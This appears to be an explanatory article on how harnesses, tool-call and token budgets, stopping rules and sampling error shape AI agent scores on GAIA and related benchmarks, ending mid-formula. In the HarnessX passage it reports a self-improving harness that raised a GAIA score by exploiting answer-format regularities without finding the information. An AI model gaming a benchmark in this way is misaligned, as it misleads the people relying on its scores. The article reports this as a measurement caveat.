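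Opus 4's low score in the generalist harness is much more suspicious. With high reasoning, the model scored 64.8% in the same harness, more than twice its score without high reasoning. The same change added only 8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Princeton's leaderboard page, *GAIA Benchmark*, also breaks the scores down by level. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 scored 34% at Level 1, 28% at Level 2 and 31% at Level 3 in the generalist harness. In Hugging Face's harness, its scores fell from 66% to 57% to 42%, as expected with harder questions. The roughly equal failure rate on easy and hard questions in the generalist harness suggests that something stopped runs regardless of difficulty.

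Kapoor and colleagues describe how that could happen, though not in connection with this run. If an agent reaches a provider's request limit and the harness neither retries nor reports the error, the evaluation framework marks the answer wrong. They could afford only one run for most combinations, so they could not repeat runs to check for bad ones. The Opus result is therefore weak evidence that some models suit some harnesses, but a good example of how a score can depend on the software around the model in ways unrelated to its design.

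Stronger evidence that some models suit particular harnesses comes from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites that HAL also includes. Its two harnesses there are SeeAct, which analyzes screenshots, and Browser-Use, which controls the browser through automation software. GPT-5 scored higher with SeeAct (42.3%) than with Browser-Use (32.0%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with Browser-Use (38.3%) than with SeeAct (28.3%). Other OpenAI and Claude models mostly followed the same pattern, so one bad run can't explain it.

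HAL's GAIA results also suggest that different combinations of model and harness solve different questions. The best of the 23 combinations answered 107 questions correctly, but 159 questions had a correct answer from at least one combination. Some of the extra correct answers must be luck, since each question got 23 attempts. The difference still helps explain the appeal of systems that choose a model or harness for each question.

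### Letting a program improve the harness

Starace and HAL's team compared fixed harnesses written by people. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team had an AI agent rewrite the harness after observing its failures. The team divided the harness into small components that act at set points in a run, such as just before a call to the model or just after a tool returns a result, so that a program can replace one component without affecting the others.

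In the improvement process, Claude Opus 4.6 summarizes the logs of the last round of runs, proposes changes, writes them, and reviews them. A fixed rule then rejects any change that makes the agent fail a question it had solved before. The process ran for up to 15 rounds on the same 103 GAIA questions. The agent had two attempts per question in each round, and the scores are pass@2, which counts a question as solved if either attempt succeeds.

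| Model answering the questions | Starting harness | Best harness found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 20.3% | 37.4% |

The small model gained most, which fits the clean comparison in Starace's study, where the choice of harness affected Haiku most. GPT-5.4 gained nothing, and its score had fallen to 49.5% by the end of the changes.

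The team blames changes that helped some questions and hurt others. The rule against breaking solved questions should have prevented this, but it can miss a decline because each question gets two attempts. If a change lowers the chance of solving a question from 95% to 60% per attempt, at least one of two attempts still succeeds 84% of the time. The rule will therefore usually allow the change, and the losses from several such changes can add up.

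To avoid these conflicts, the team gave GPT-5.4 several versions of the harness and sent each question to the version with the best record. Its score rose to 87.4%, or 90 of the 103 questions, and did not fall afterwards. A simpler system, in which a single agent made all the changes, reached 86.4%, one question fewer, so the four-stage process added little accuracy. The team attributes the gain to the separate versions and the detailed logs.

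It is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions. The team measured every gain on the same questions it had used to improve the harness, and it reported the best round, which favors lucky results. The 87.4% score is especially doubtful because the system chose among versions partly based on which ones had already solved similar or identical questions. For a question outside the set, the system uses the version with the best overall record, so it loses the advantage of choosing a version for each question.

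In one of the team's own examples, a change to Sonnet's harness in round 10 raised its GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%. The logs later showed that the harness had passed some of the newly solved questions by exploiting regularities in the answer format, without finding the information. The system detected this in the next round and restricted the tool, but it had already accepted the change because the score went up.

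The project also trained the Qwen model on the logs while the harness was changing, which raised its best score from 37.4% to 41.7%. In such a system, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because the model learns habits that an earlier harness had to enforce.

### The model's score or the agent's

Researchers disagree about what these differences mean. Some consider the harness part of what GAIA measures, since the leaderboard accepts any system. People don't use a bare model to look up clinical trials, and a company choosing an assistant cares whether the complete system finds the right answer at an acceptable price. A team that builds a reliable page fetcher has made a better assistant without training a model. On this view, Gemini's 17-point gain in Starace's study is progress in building agents.

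On the other view, a clumsy harness makes a model look weaker than it is, which matters to anyone forecasting AI progress or judging whether a model is dangerous. Starace notes that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, treats its published results as lower bounds for this reason. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it and 62.2% with a lot of effort.

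If the harness is part of the result, a GAIA score applies only to one combination of model and harness, and a developer who puts the same model in a different harness shouldn't expect to match it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored differently in HAL's two harnesses. An advertisement that gives a GAIA score as a property of the model alone leaves out the harness's contribution.

The idea of a hidden ability has a different weakness, because nobody can measure that ability directly. Removing the harness doesn't reveal it, since a model without tools can answer only from memory. The best score over every possible harness would be a better definition, but the best score anyone finds depends on how long they look. Tuning harnesses for two of its models took METR two to three engineer-weeks, and the HarnessX team used 107.8 million tokens to improve GPT-5.4's harness. With enough tuning on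 the same questions, a harness can also end up containing hints about the answers. A fair estimate of a model's ability therefore needs a stated amount of tuning effort and a final test on questions not used for tuning.

Starace recommends running at least one alternative harness when comparing models, to see whether the result holds. This costs little on Level 1 and 2 questions, where the most expensive combination in the study cost less than $200 for 258 attempts. It would also have shown immediately that Opus's ReAct score was weak. Using the same harness for every model can favor whichever model suits it, although it looks fairer.

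The harness probably matters less when models are far apart. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, which found that changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the ranking mostly stable. Starace's own Level 2 results fit this. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku fifth in all three harnesses, and only the top three models changed places.

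## How tool calls and token budgets relate to success

Most of the cost of a long agent run comes from text that the model has already read. Suppose each tool call adds k tokens to the context and the harness keeps them all. The model reads no tool output at its first step, k tokens at its second, 2k at its third, and so on. Over n steps, the last of which gives the answer, it reads

k × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = k·n(n − 1)/2

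tokens of tool output. With k = 3,000, the model reads 135,000 tokens in ten steps and 2.34 million in forty, so four times as many steps mean 17 times as much reading. At $1.25 per million input tokens, the price of GPT-5 in September 2025, the ten-step run costs 17 cents and the forty-step run costs $2.93. The tenth step alone costs about 3 cents and the fortieth about 15 cents. The formula leaves out the prompt, the tool descriptions and the model's own writing, which add to the total.

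### Caching, summarizing and dropping old results

Model providers offer a discount, called caching, when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. In the forty-step run, the model reads 117,000 new tokens and 2.22 million repeated ones. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill equals that of about 340,000 full-price tokens, a seventh of the original. But the total still grows with the square of the number of steps, and the context fills up just as fast.

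Summarizing slows the growth in the number of tokens read. If a model replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after every ten steps, the forty-step run reads about 700,000 tokens, including what the model reads to write the summaries. Each further ten steps add a little under 190,000. Summarizing loses detail, and each new summary changes the start of the context, so the next request gets little or no caching discount.

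Summarizing an agent's history too often can use more tokens than it saves. In *Efficient Agents* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO compared six ways of keeping an agent's history, using GPT-4.1 on GAIA's validation set. An agent that kept its full history used 243,000 tokens per question and scored 53.3%. One that summarized every step, stored the summaries and looked up the relevant ones used 367,000 tokens and scored 51.5%. The best design was a simpler one that kept the agent's actions and the tool results but dropped its written reasoning. It scored 56.4% with 194,000 tokens. Its lead over the full-history agent is only five questions and could be luck, but it showed no loss of accuracy and used a fifth fewer tokens.

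An agent can instead keep its reasoning and drop old tool results. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept only the latest result in the context. In the forty-step example, this would cut the tokens read from 2.34 million to 117,000. On BrowseComp, their agent was about as accurate as when it kept everything. The model has to write down what it needs from each result before that result is dropped. On the astronaut question, it would have to note each person's time in space while reading that person's biography.

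Even with old results removed, tokens cost far more than the tool calls themselves. Liu and colleagues priced each search or page fetch at a tenth of a cent. A plain ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 16 of these calls per BrowseComp question, which accounted for 1.6 cents of the 9.9-cent total.

### Hard questions, expensive systems and higher limits

The claim that agents do better when they use more calls or tokens can mean several things. It can be about one agent, whose successful runs may be longer or shorter than its failures on other questions, or about whether systems that use more calls or tokens score higher than other systems. A developer deciding whether to allow more calls needs a different experiment, in which the same system answers the same questions with a higher limit.

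These comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose an agent is given 100 questions, half easy and half hard. With no set number of calls, it makes 5 on an easy question and 30 on a hard one.

| | Easy (50 questions) | Hard (50 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with a limit of 10 calls | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct with a limit of 40 calls | 45 | 20 | 65 |

With a limit of 40 tool calls, the agent gets 90% of its short runs right but only 40% of its long ones. Its failed runs average 26 calls and its successful runs 13. The long runs are long because the questions are hard. Cutting the limit to 10 because long runs fail more often would lose 15 correct answers.

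In the OPPO experiments on GAIA, an agent limited to 12 steps used 103,000 tokens per Level 1 question and got 70% right, but used 506,000 per Level 3 question and got 31% right. Yet when the team raised the limit from 4 steps to 8, the number of correct Level 3 answers doubled, from 4 to 8 out of 26.

### Systems that spend more

Across the models in HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that accuracy and token use were positively correlated on 6 of 9 benchmarks. They don't name the six in their main text, so GAIA may or may not be among them. Cost was a poorer guide to accuracy. The most expensive run was among the best for its cost on only one benchmark, so on the other eight a cheaper run did at least as well. Models can also rank differently by token use than by cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most accurate for its token use on three of the eight benchmarks where it ran, but for its cost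 on only one. Prices also change fast. OpenAI's o3, for example, had become 80% cheaper since its release.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much stronger relation. The system lets several copies of Claude research a question together. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

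Explained variance depends on what the researchers varied, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that tokens produce 80% of a score. If Anthropic tried a wide range of token budgets and only a few similar models, token use would explain most of the differences even if the choice of model matters a lot. Anthropic's post doesn't specify which configurations the company compared, or whether the variance is between systems or between single runs. It reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

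The relation disappears on GAIA when the model stays the same. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran GPT-4.1 on all 165 validation questions in a single-agent harness and in six published multi-agent designs, which they rebuilt with common tools and scoring.

| Harness | Correct, of 165 | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis, a planner that assigns subtasks | 77 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
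| CAMEL, agents with fixed roles | 65 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
| ChatEval, a debate between roles | 63 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| Single agent | 62 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 61 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts | 60 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |
| AutoGen, agents in conversation | 59 | 35.8% | 383,000 |

The most accurate harness used the fewest tokens. ChatEval used four times as many tokens as the single agent and got one more question right, while EvoAgent used more than three times as many and got two fewer right. The correlation between tokens and accuracy in this table is about −0.3, but that comes almost entirely from Jarvis. The other six harnesses are too close together to rank, and each harness had only one run. With a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six multi-agent designs.

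Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It answered 110 questions correctly (66.7%) with only 53,000 tokens per question. This token count is hard to compare with those of the other runs because the runtime, limits and batching all differed. It may also be too low, since the logs record only part of what the program did. The agent did better at Level 3 (69%) than at Level 1 (60%), which is unusual enough to justify a second run. In Starace's harness comparison, the harness that made the most calls was generally not the most accurate, so that comparison doesn't support a simple link between calls and accuracy either.

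Some developers train models to search for longer. *MiroThinker* (2025) presents open research models meant for runs with hundreds of tool calls, and reports 81.9% on GAIA, averaged over eight runs. The smaller versions, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, scored 66.4% and 73.5%. Because the models differ in size, these scores can't show how much the long runs contributed. Liu and colleagues object that training models to search for longer often leads to redundant calls.

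In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used two versions of reinforcement learning to train search agents based on a 4-billion-parameter model. One version averaged 80 turns and 8.7 million tokens, and the other 63 turns and 6.7 million. The version that searched longer averaged 64.7 across five benchmarks, including GAIA, against 61.2 for the other. Even in this closer comparison, the better training may have produced both the longer searches and the higher score.

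### Why several agents use more tokens than one

The formula suggests that dividing the work among several agents should save tokens. One agent taking forty steps reads 2.34 million tokens, while four agents with separate contexts, taking ten steps each, read 540,000 in total.

Multi-agent systems usually use more tokens because they do more work. Anthropic estimates that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On an internal research test, Claude Opus 4 directing a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. If those averages apply to that test, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent to nearly double its score.

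The gain from using several agents depends on whether the task divides easily. Anthropic gives the example of finding every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each company can be looked up separately, and a single agent that did so one at a time failed. GAIA questions often have steps that depend on one another. In the astronaut question, an agent must identify the man in the photograph before it can list the members of his group, but nine agents could then look up the nine biographies at once.

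### What happened when researchers raised the limit

The OPPO study includes a direct test on GAIA. The team ran the same GPT-4.1 agent with a limit of 4, 8 or 12 steps. The percentages in *Efficient Agents* correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Step limit | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | Overall | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 34 | 4 | 41.8% | 88,000 |
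| 8 | 37 | 42 | 8 | 52.7% | 171,000 |
| 12 | 37 | 43 | 8 | 53.3% | 243,000 |

Raising the limit from 4 steps to 8 produced 18 more correct answers, and raising it from 8 to 12 produced one more. Token use kept rising, so the agent was using the extra steps. At Level 3, it rose from 300,000 to 506,000 tokens per question with no additional correct answers. Eight steps allowed a lot of searching because the agent in this harness could turn one query into ten reworded ones. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of 12 steps.

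On BrowseComp, a plain ReAct agent often didn't use the higher limit at all. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a separate allowance for searches and for page fetches:

| Limit for each tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |

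The agent stopped because it accepted an early answer or treated the search as stuck. It reached a limit of 50 searches on only 0.8% of questions. The 2-point rise in accuracy between limits of 30 and 100 may therefore be mostly luck, especially since accuracy with a limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The scores are low by current standards, as Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 85.9% on BrowseComp in the comparison by Dou and colleagues.

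Results on coding tasks were very different. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 36.8% of the bugs with a limit of 50 tool calls and 63.0% with a limit of 70. It averaged 46 calls with the lower limit, so many runs must have reached that limit before finishing. Raising the limit helps when the old one was cutting off useful work, and a developer can check for that by counting the runs that reach it.

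Dou and colleagues used finished runs to estimate how a limit on rounds would affect accuracy. Of their agent's correct answers on BrowseComp, 50% came within 20 rounds, 89% within 120 and 93% within 200. The agent scored 56% overall, so stopping every run at 20, 120 or 200 rounds would give about 28%, 50% or 52%. These estimates don't account for how the agent would behave if it knew about the limit. It might search more directly, or at least offer a guess before reaching it.

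An agent can also use more tokens by reasoning longer at each step. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at lower and higher reasoning effort across several benchmarks and harnesses, and higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On GAIA, the effect could depend on the harness. With higher effort, o4-mini's accuracy fell 4 points in HAL's general-purpose harness but rose 8 points in Hugging Face's.

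Extra reasoning gave equal or lower results in 21 of 36 comparisons (58%), and about half would come out that way by chance if it had no effect. This is better evidence that extra reasoning gave no consistent gain than that it did harm. The extra effort was also modest for the Claude models, whose high setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

### Where the extra budget goes

Wider search seems to be one of the better uses of tokens. When the OPPO team let its agent search five sources instead of only Google and Wikipedia, its score rose from 53.3% to 59.4% and it used slightly fewer tokens. In JoyAgent's tests, however, combining three engines did worse than Google alone, so the benefit probably depends on how the harness merges the results. Turning each query into ten variants instead of three raised the OPPO agent's score from 49.1% to 53.3% and increased token use by 13%. These gains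 are ten and seven questions, so they could be due to chance, but they took few or no extra tokens.

Checking an answer before submitting it takes more tokens and has had mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks other than GAIA, agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. But agents may verify more often when they have a solid result to check.

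Liu and colleagues tested answer checking more directly with BATS, a system that plans its searches and checks its answers according to the remaining budget. It first separates clues that suggest candidates from clues that can test one. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step marks each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. The system then accepts the answer, keeps searching, or starts again from a summary of what went wrong. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first accepted answer. It scored 15.4% without the checking step, 17.0% without the planning step, and 14.6% without either.

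BATS scored even higher, 24.6%, when it spent the rest of its budget on new attempts and had a model choose among the accepted answers. The 6-point gain means many of the first answers to pass the check were wrong.

Dou and colleagues built an agent that tries to disprove its candidate answers. A second agent with its own context looks for evidence against each candidate and reports the clues that don't fit. Adding the second agent to an untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised its BrowseComp score from 32.7% to 39.0% but lowered its GAIA score from 65.0% to 62.1%, a difference of about three questions. After training for this kind of work, the model scored 56.0% on BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA. BrowseComp questions list many conditions that a wrong candidate is likely to break, so the second agent has many ways to find a mismatch. Many GAIA questions are a chain of instructions, and checking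 the answer means following the chain again.

Agents can also lose correct answers during discussion. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final answer on 371 school mathematics problems in one ChatEval run. The discussion changed 36 answers from correct to wrong and 6 from wrong to correct. In one example, the agents' messages still contained the right answer, but the final output did not.

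The simplest use of a larger budget is to run the agent several times and take a vote. Suppose each attempt is right 40% of the time and three attempts vote, with a random choice if all three differ. If every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, the vote is right only when at least two attempts are:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

If wrong attempts never agree with one another, a single right answer also wins a third of the time against two different wrong ones, which adds

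(3 × 0.4 × 0.6²) / 3 = 0.144

and brings the total to about 50%. Voting therefore helps with scattered errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, and makes shared errors worse. Three agents that all misread the caption of the Moon photograph will outvote nobody but the one that read it correctly. Either way, the cost triples. (Pass@k is a way of reporting scores and doesn't give the user an answer.)

Repeated attempts seem to bring small gains on GAIA. OpenAI's Deep Research gained 5 points from a method that drew on 64 attempts. The OPPO team tried a similar method at each step, with the agent proposing several next actions and GPT-4o picking the best. With one, two and four proposals, the agent got 88, 90 and 89 questions right, while token use rose by a third.

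Agents can use up the rest of the budget on searches that find nothing useful. Anthropic's early agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and kept going when they already had enough information. If the source page for a GAIA question is no longer online, raising the limit mostly increases the cost.

### When to stop

In theory, an agent should take another step only if the step is worth its price. Let V be the value of a correct answer and Δp the amount by which the next step raises the chance of getting one. The step is worth taking if

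V × Δp > cost of the step.

When the harness keeps all tool results, step n uses roughly k(n − 1) tokens, so each step uses more than the last. Because Δp usually falls once the agent has tried its best leads, at some point another step is no longer worth the tokens. Nobody knows Δp during a run, so developers use rules to approximate it.

A fixed limit on tool calls or tokens is the crudest stopping rule, but it's the only one that reliably ends a loop. Below that limit, most harnesses let the model decide when to stop, and it can give up too early, as Hugging Face's agent often did on BrowseComp. To keep a ReAct agent going, Liu and colleagues reminded it that budget remained each time it proposed an answer. Its accuracy rose and then levelled off.

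Showing the agent its budget helped more. Budget Tracker adds a short note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, and the first prompt explains how to search with a large or small budget. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three search benchmarks. Each gain is about the size of the variation between runs, but gains in all nine comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

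On BrowseComp, the agent with the note scored 12.8% with a limit of 10 calls per tool, at 6.8 cents per question. The plain agent scored 12.6% with a limit of 100, at 9.9 cents. The limit mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, where, with a limit of 50 calls, the note raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost.

An agent can also use a check on its answers to decide when to stop. On BrowseComp-ZH, BATS with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at the first answer that passed its check, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% with a limit of 3 calls per tool to 37.4% with a limit of 200. ReAct never exceeded 30.7%. Reaching 37% cost about 23 cents per question with BATS and more than 50 cents with repeated ReAct runs and voting. Stopping at the first accepted answer is sensible for a user who values a quick answer, even though BATS does better when it continues.

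Another approach sets the effort according to the question. Anthropic instructs its lead agent to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and sometimes more than ten subagents for complex research. Anthropic added these rules because its agents were poor at judging how much effort a task needed. Under these rules, the acne trial question would get one agent and a handful of calls. A question that looks simple but isn't may get too few calls, for example when the obvious page has disappeared.

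The system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* can change a subagent's step budget during a task. A lead agent gives each subagent a goal, a context, a set of tools and a number of steps. A subagent that runs into trouble can pause, describe what is blocking it and ask for more steps or a different goal. The lead agent, which sees the whole task, can then agree or end the subagent's work. This depends on the subagent noticing that it is in trouble, which agents with a false belief often don't.

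### Accuracy per dollar and accuracy at any price

The OPPO team ran several models in the same harness on GAIA's validation set and compared their cost per correct answer, the measure Starace used. The prices are from May 2025.

| Model | Correct, of 165 | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model | 29 | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88 | $0.52 or $0.71 | $0.98 or $1.32 |
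| o1 | 86 | $1.91 | $3.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 102 | $2.19 | $3.54 |

GPT-4.1 has two figures because the paper gives two different costs for the same run. The small Qwen model has by far the lowest cost per correct answer, although it got five out of six questions wrong, while Claude has the highest accuracy. Cost per correct answer is what a user should expect to pay when retrying until one attempt succeeds, but only if every attempt has the same chance of success and someone can recognize the right answer. Neither condition holds on GAIA. The Qwen model got no Level 3 questions right, so its cost per correct answer there is infinite, and trying again would probably not help.

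The price of each additional correct answer is more useful for choosing between two systems. Claude got 14 more questions right than GPT-4.1 for $245 to $275 more, or $17 to $20 per extra correct answer. Raising GPT-4.1's limit from 8 steps to 12 cost about $25 and produced one extra correct answer. People needed about ten minutes for a Level 2 question, so someone paid $30 an hour could answer it for roughly $5. It would be better to give a person the questions the cheaper agent got wrong if the user could identify them. Usually the user can't, so the extra accuracy may be worth the price, particularly if acting on a wrong answer is expensive.

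The OPPO team built its final agent by choosing, for each part, the setting with the lowest cost per correct answer that didn't lose much accuracy. The agent used GPT-4.1 with a limit of 8 steps, five search sources and the simple memory. It got 85 questions right at 28.5 cents per correct answer. OWL, an open multi-agent system that the team also ran, got 88 right at 39.8 cents. (The 22.8 cents in the paper's abstract is the cost for Level 1 questions only.) The OPPO agent was therefore 28% cheaper per correct answer, which is a reasonable trade for most purposes. The team found that the model made the biggest difference, followed by the step limit and the tools, while memory designs and extra proposals at each step mattered little.

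Agents can also use more time and memory without a clear gain in success. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two general-purpose agent programs, the larger OpenClaw and the lighter NanoBot, on 100 tasks outside GAIA. OpenClaw completed 31% of the tasks and NanoBot 25%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 points, so the test doesn't show that either is better. On a subset of 23 tasks with detailed measurements, OpenClaw typically took three times as long and used 19 times as much memory at its peak.

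Salman and colleagues also counted the tasks on which one program did at least as well as the other while using no more time or memory. NanoBot had 18 of these 23 wins, but in ten of them both programs failed and NanoBot won only by using fewer resources. Among the ten tasks that at least one program completed fully or in part, NanoBot won eight. A table of average time and memory use would combine both kinds of win, but only wins on tasks completed at least in part are useful to someone who needs the task done.

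## Why published GAIA scores are hard to compare

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* reports three GAIA scores for the same agent, built by the Chinese retailer JD.com: 75.2% on the validation set with one attempt per question, 82.4% on the same questions when the best of three attempts counted, and 67.1% on the test set. The differences come from the questions, how the developers counted attempts, and luck. If another team's table lists only one of these scores, the agent could appear up to about 15 points better or worse depending on which one it is.

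### Different sets of questions

JoyAgent's 8-point drop from validation to test is barely small enough to be chance. The mix of difficulty levels explains almost none of it, since JoyAgent would have scored 74.9% on the test set if it had matched its validation accuracy at each level. Tuning is a likelier reason. JoyAgent's developers compared models, search engines and agent designs on the validation questions, and its 75.2% validation score was the highest in those comparisons, so the chosen settings probably suit those questions better than new ones.

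The same paper also mixes scores from two question sets in one table. It lists WebShaper, an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model, at 69.2% on Level 1, 50.0% on Level 2 and 16.6% on Level 3. The full validation set has 53 Level 1 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 53 gives 69.2%, but 27 out of 39 does. All three figures fit the 103-question text-only subset, which has 39, 52 and 12 questions at the three levels. JoyAgent's row covers all 165 validation questions. The text-only subset leaves out most questions with images or files and has a smaller share of Level 3 questions (12% against 16%), so an agent that reads only text scores higher on it than on the full set.

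Some researchers test agents on their own sample of GAIA questions. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) tests an agent that adds tools and context only when a check on its work fails. The agent scored about 27% on 40 text-only validation questions from Levels 1 and 2, which is not meaningfully comparable to a score on the full set.

Third-party rankings can hide these differences. Steel.dev ranks Manus, a commercial agent with a self-reported score of 86.5%, directly below an official test-set submission that scored 86.71%. It also ranks OpenAI's two Deep Research scores, which come from validation questions, among the test-set results.

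### Scoring rules and attempts

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* first applies a matching rule like GAIA's. If an answer fails, a language model decides whether it means the same as the reference. This fallback would probably accept "White; 5,876" on the astronaut question, which the official function rejects. With 165 questions, each additional answer the fallback accepts adds 0.6 percentage points, and it can never lower a score. Comparisons within the paper remain fair because it scores every system the same way, but the leaderboard doesn't use the fallback.

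JoyAgent gets 136 questions right when scored on the best of three attempts and 124 when scored on a single attempt. Even "one attempt" can involve different amounts of work. JoyAgent runs two complete agent systems on each question, and a critic model compares their work and writes the final answer. The better of the two systems scored 71.5% alone, so combining them added about six correct answers for more than twice the work.

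GAIA's maintainers averaged several runs where possible in their paper, but the official leaderboard lists only the best run. Teams that submit more often are therefore more likely to get a high score by luck.

### Limits, failed runs and vague model names

Researchers also choose how long an agent may work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 minutes per GAIA question, while OpenAI's Deep Research takes 5 to 30 minutes. Babu allowed 16 model calls and 24 tool calls per question.

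Crashed runs can change which agent wins. Babu compared AgentBetta with Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its failures and tries again, and planned 120 runs of each. Sixty of the 240 runs produced nothing to score, and 55 of those were Reflexion's. The result depends on what happens to them:

| Treatment of unscored runs | AgentBetta | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 27.0% (31 of 115) | 38.5% (25 of 65) |
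| Average by question, using only questions where both agents have a score | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| Count them as wrong | 25.8% (31 of 120) | 20.8% (25 of 120) |

Babu uses the middle row and calls the comparison exploratory. Most of the lost runs were failures of the model provider, so they aren't evidence about either agent. But in eight of them, Reflexion had used up the model calls it shared with the scoring model, which then couldn't mark its answer. An agent that uses its whole allowance without delivering an answer has arguably failed, though the test's design made the problem worse here.

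Published model names can be too vague for someone to repeat a test. JoyAgent's table lists one rival system's models as "Claude-3-7 etc." In JoyAgent's own harness, moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score from 68.3% to 75.2%, so the model version can change a score by several points.

### Sampling error

Suppose two teams agree on all of these conventions. Their scores still rest on a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would give different results. For a score p on n questions, the 95% interval is roughly

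p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 65% on the 165-question validation set, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/165) = 0.037. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way.

| Score | Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 165 (validation set) | ±7.3 points |
| 60% | 103 (text-only subset) | ±9.5 points |
| 93% | 301 (test set) | ±2.9 points |
| 50% | 26 (Level 3 of the validation set) | ±19.2 points |
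| 27% | 40 (Babu's sample) | ±13.8 points |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many questions. Level 3 scores on the validation set are therefore nearly useless for ranking agents, although many papers report them to one decimal place. The formula becomes less accurate near 0% and 100%, where Wilson's method is better. It gives an interval of 90.0% to 95.7% for the leaderboard record of 93.36%.

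The intervals describe how well a score predicts performance on similar new questions. Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and the rest from the agent giving different answers on different days.

### Comparing two agents on the same questions

When two agents answer the same questions, the luck of the draw affects both, and only the questions on which they disagree carry information. Let b be the number that only agent A got right and c the number that only agent B got right. The difference in their scores is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

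√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose agent A answers 119 of 165 questions correctly and agent B answers 107, a gap of 7.3 points. If they answered two separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval around the gap would be about ±10 points, which is wide enough to include zero. If they answered the same questions, and A alone solved 20 of them while B alone solved 8, the interval would shrink to ±6.2 points and exclude zero. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved a question the other missed, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 3.6% of the time.

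Babu used this approach on 191 tasks from BFCL, a test of whether models write valid tool calls. AgentBetta led a plain ReAct agent by 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.9. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have made that interval twice as wide. Averaging three runs per task also helped a little.

The coin-flip test also settles some cases without per-question data. The current GAIA record is three questions ahead of the systems it overtook. The evidence for the new system would be strongest if it had solved every question a rival solved plus three more. Even then, equally good systems would produce a 3-to-0 split in one direction or the other a quarter of the time.

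The leaderboard shows only totals for the test set, so outsiders can't use it to compare two agents question by question. They can do this on the validation set if both teams publish their agents' answers.

### How much the same agent varies

Rabanser and colleagues, from the Princeton team behind HAL, measured the day-to-day variation. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times each on the 165 validation questions, using HAL's generalist harness. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero on models that allowed it.

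Their outcome consistency is the average over all questions of

(2p − 1)²,

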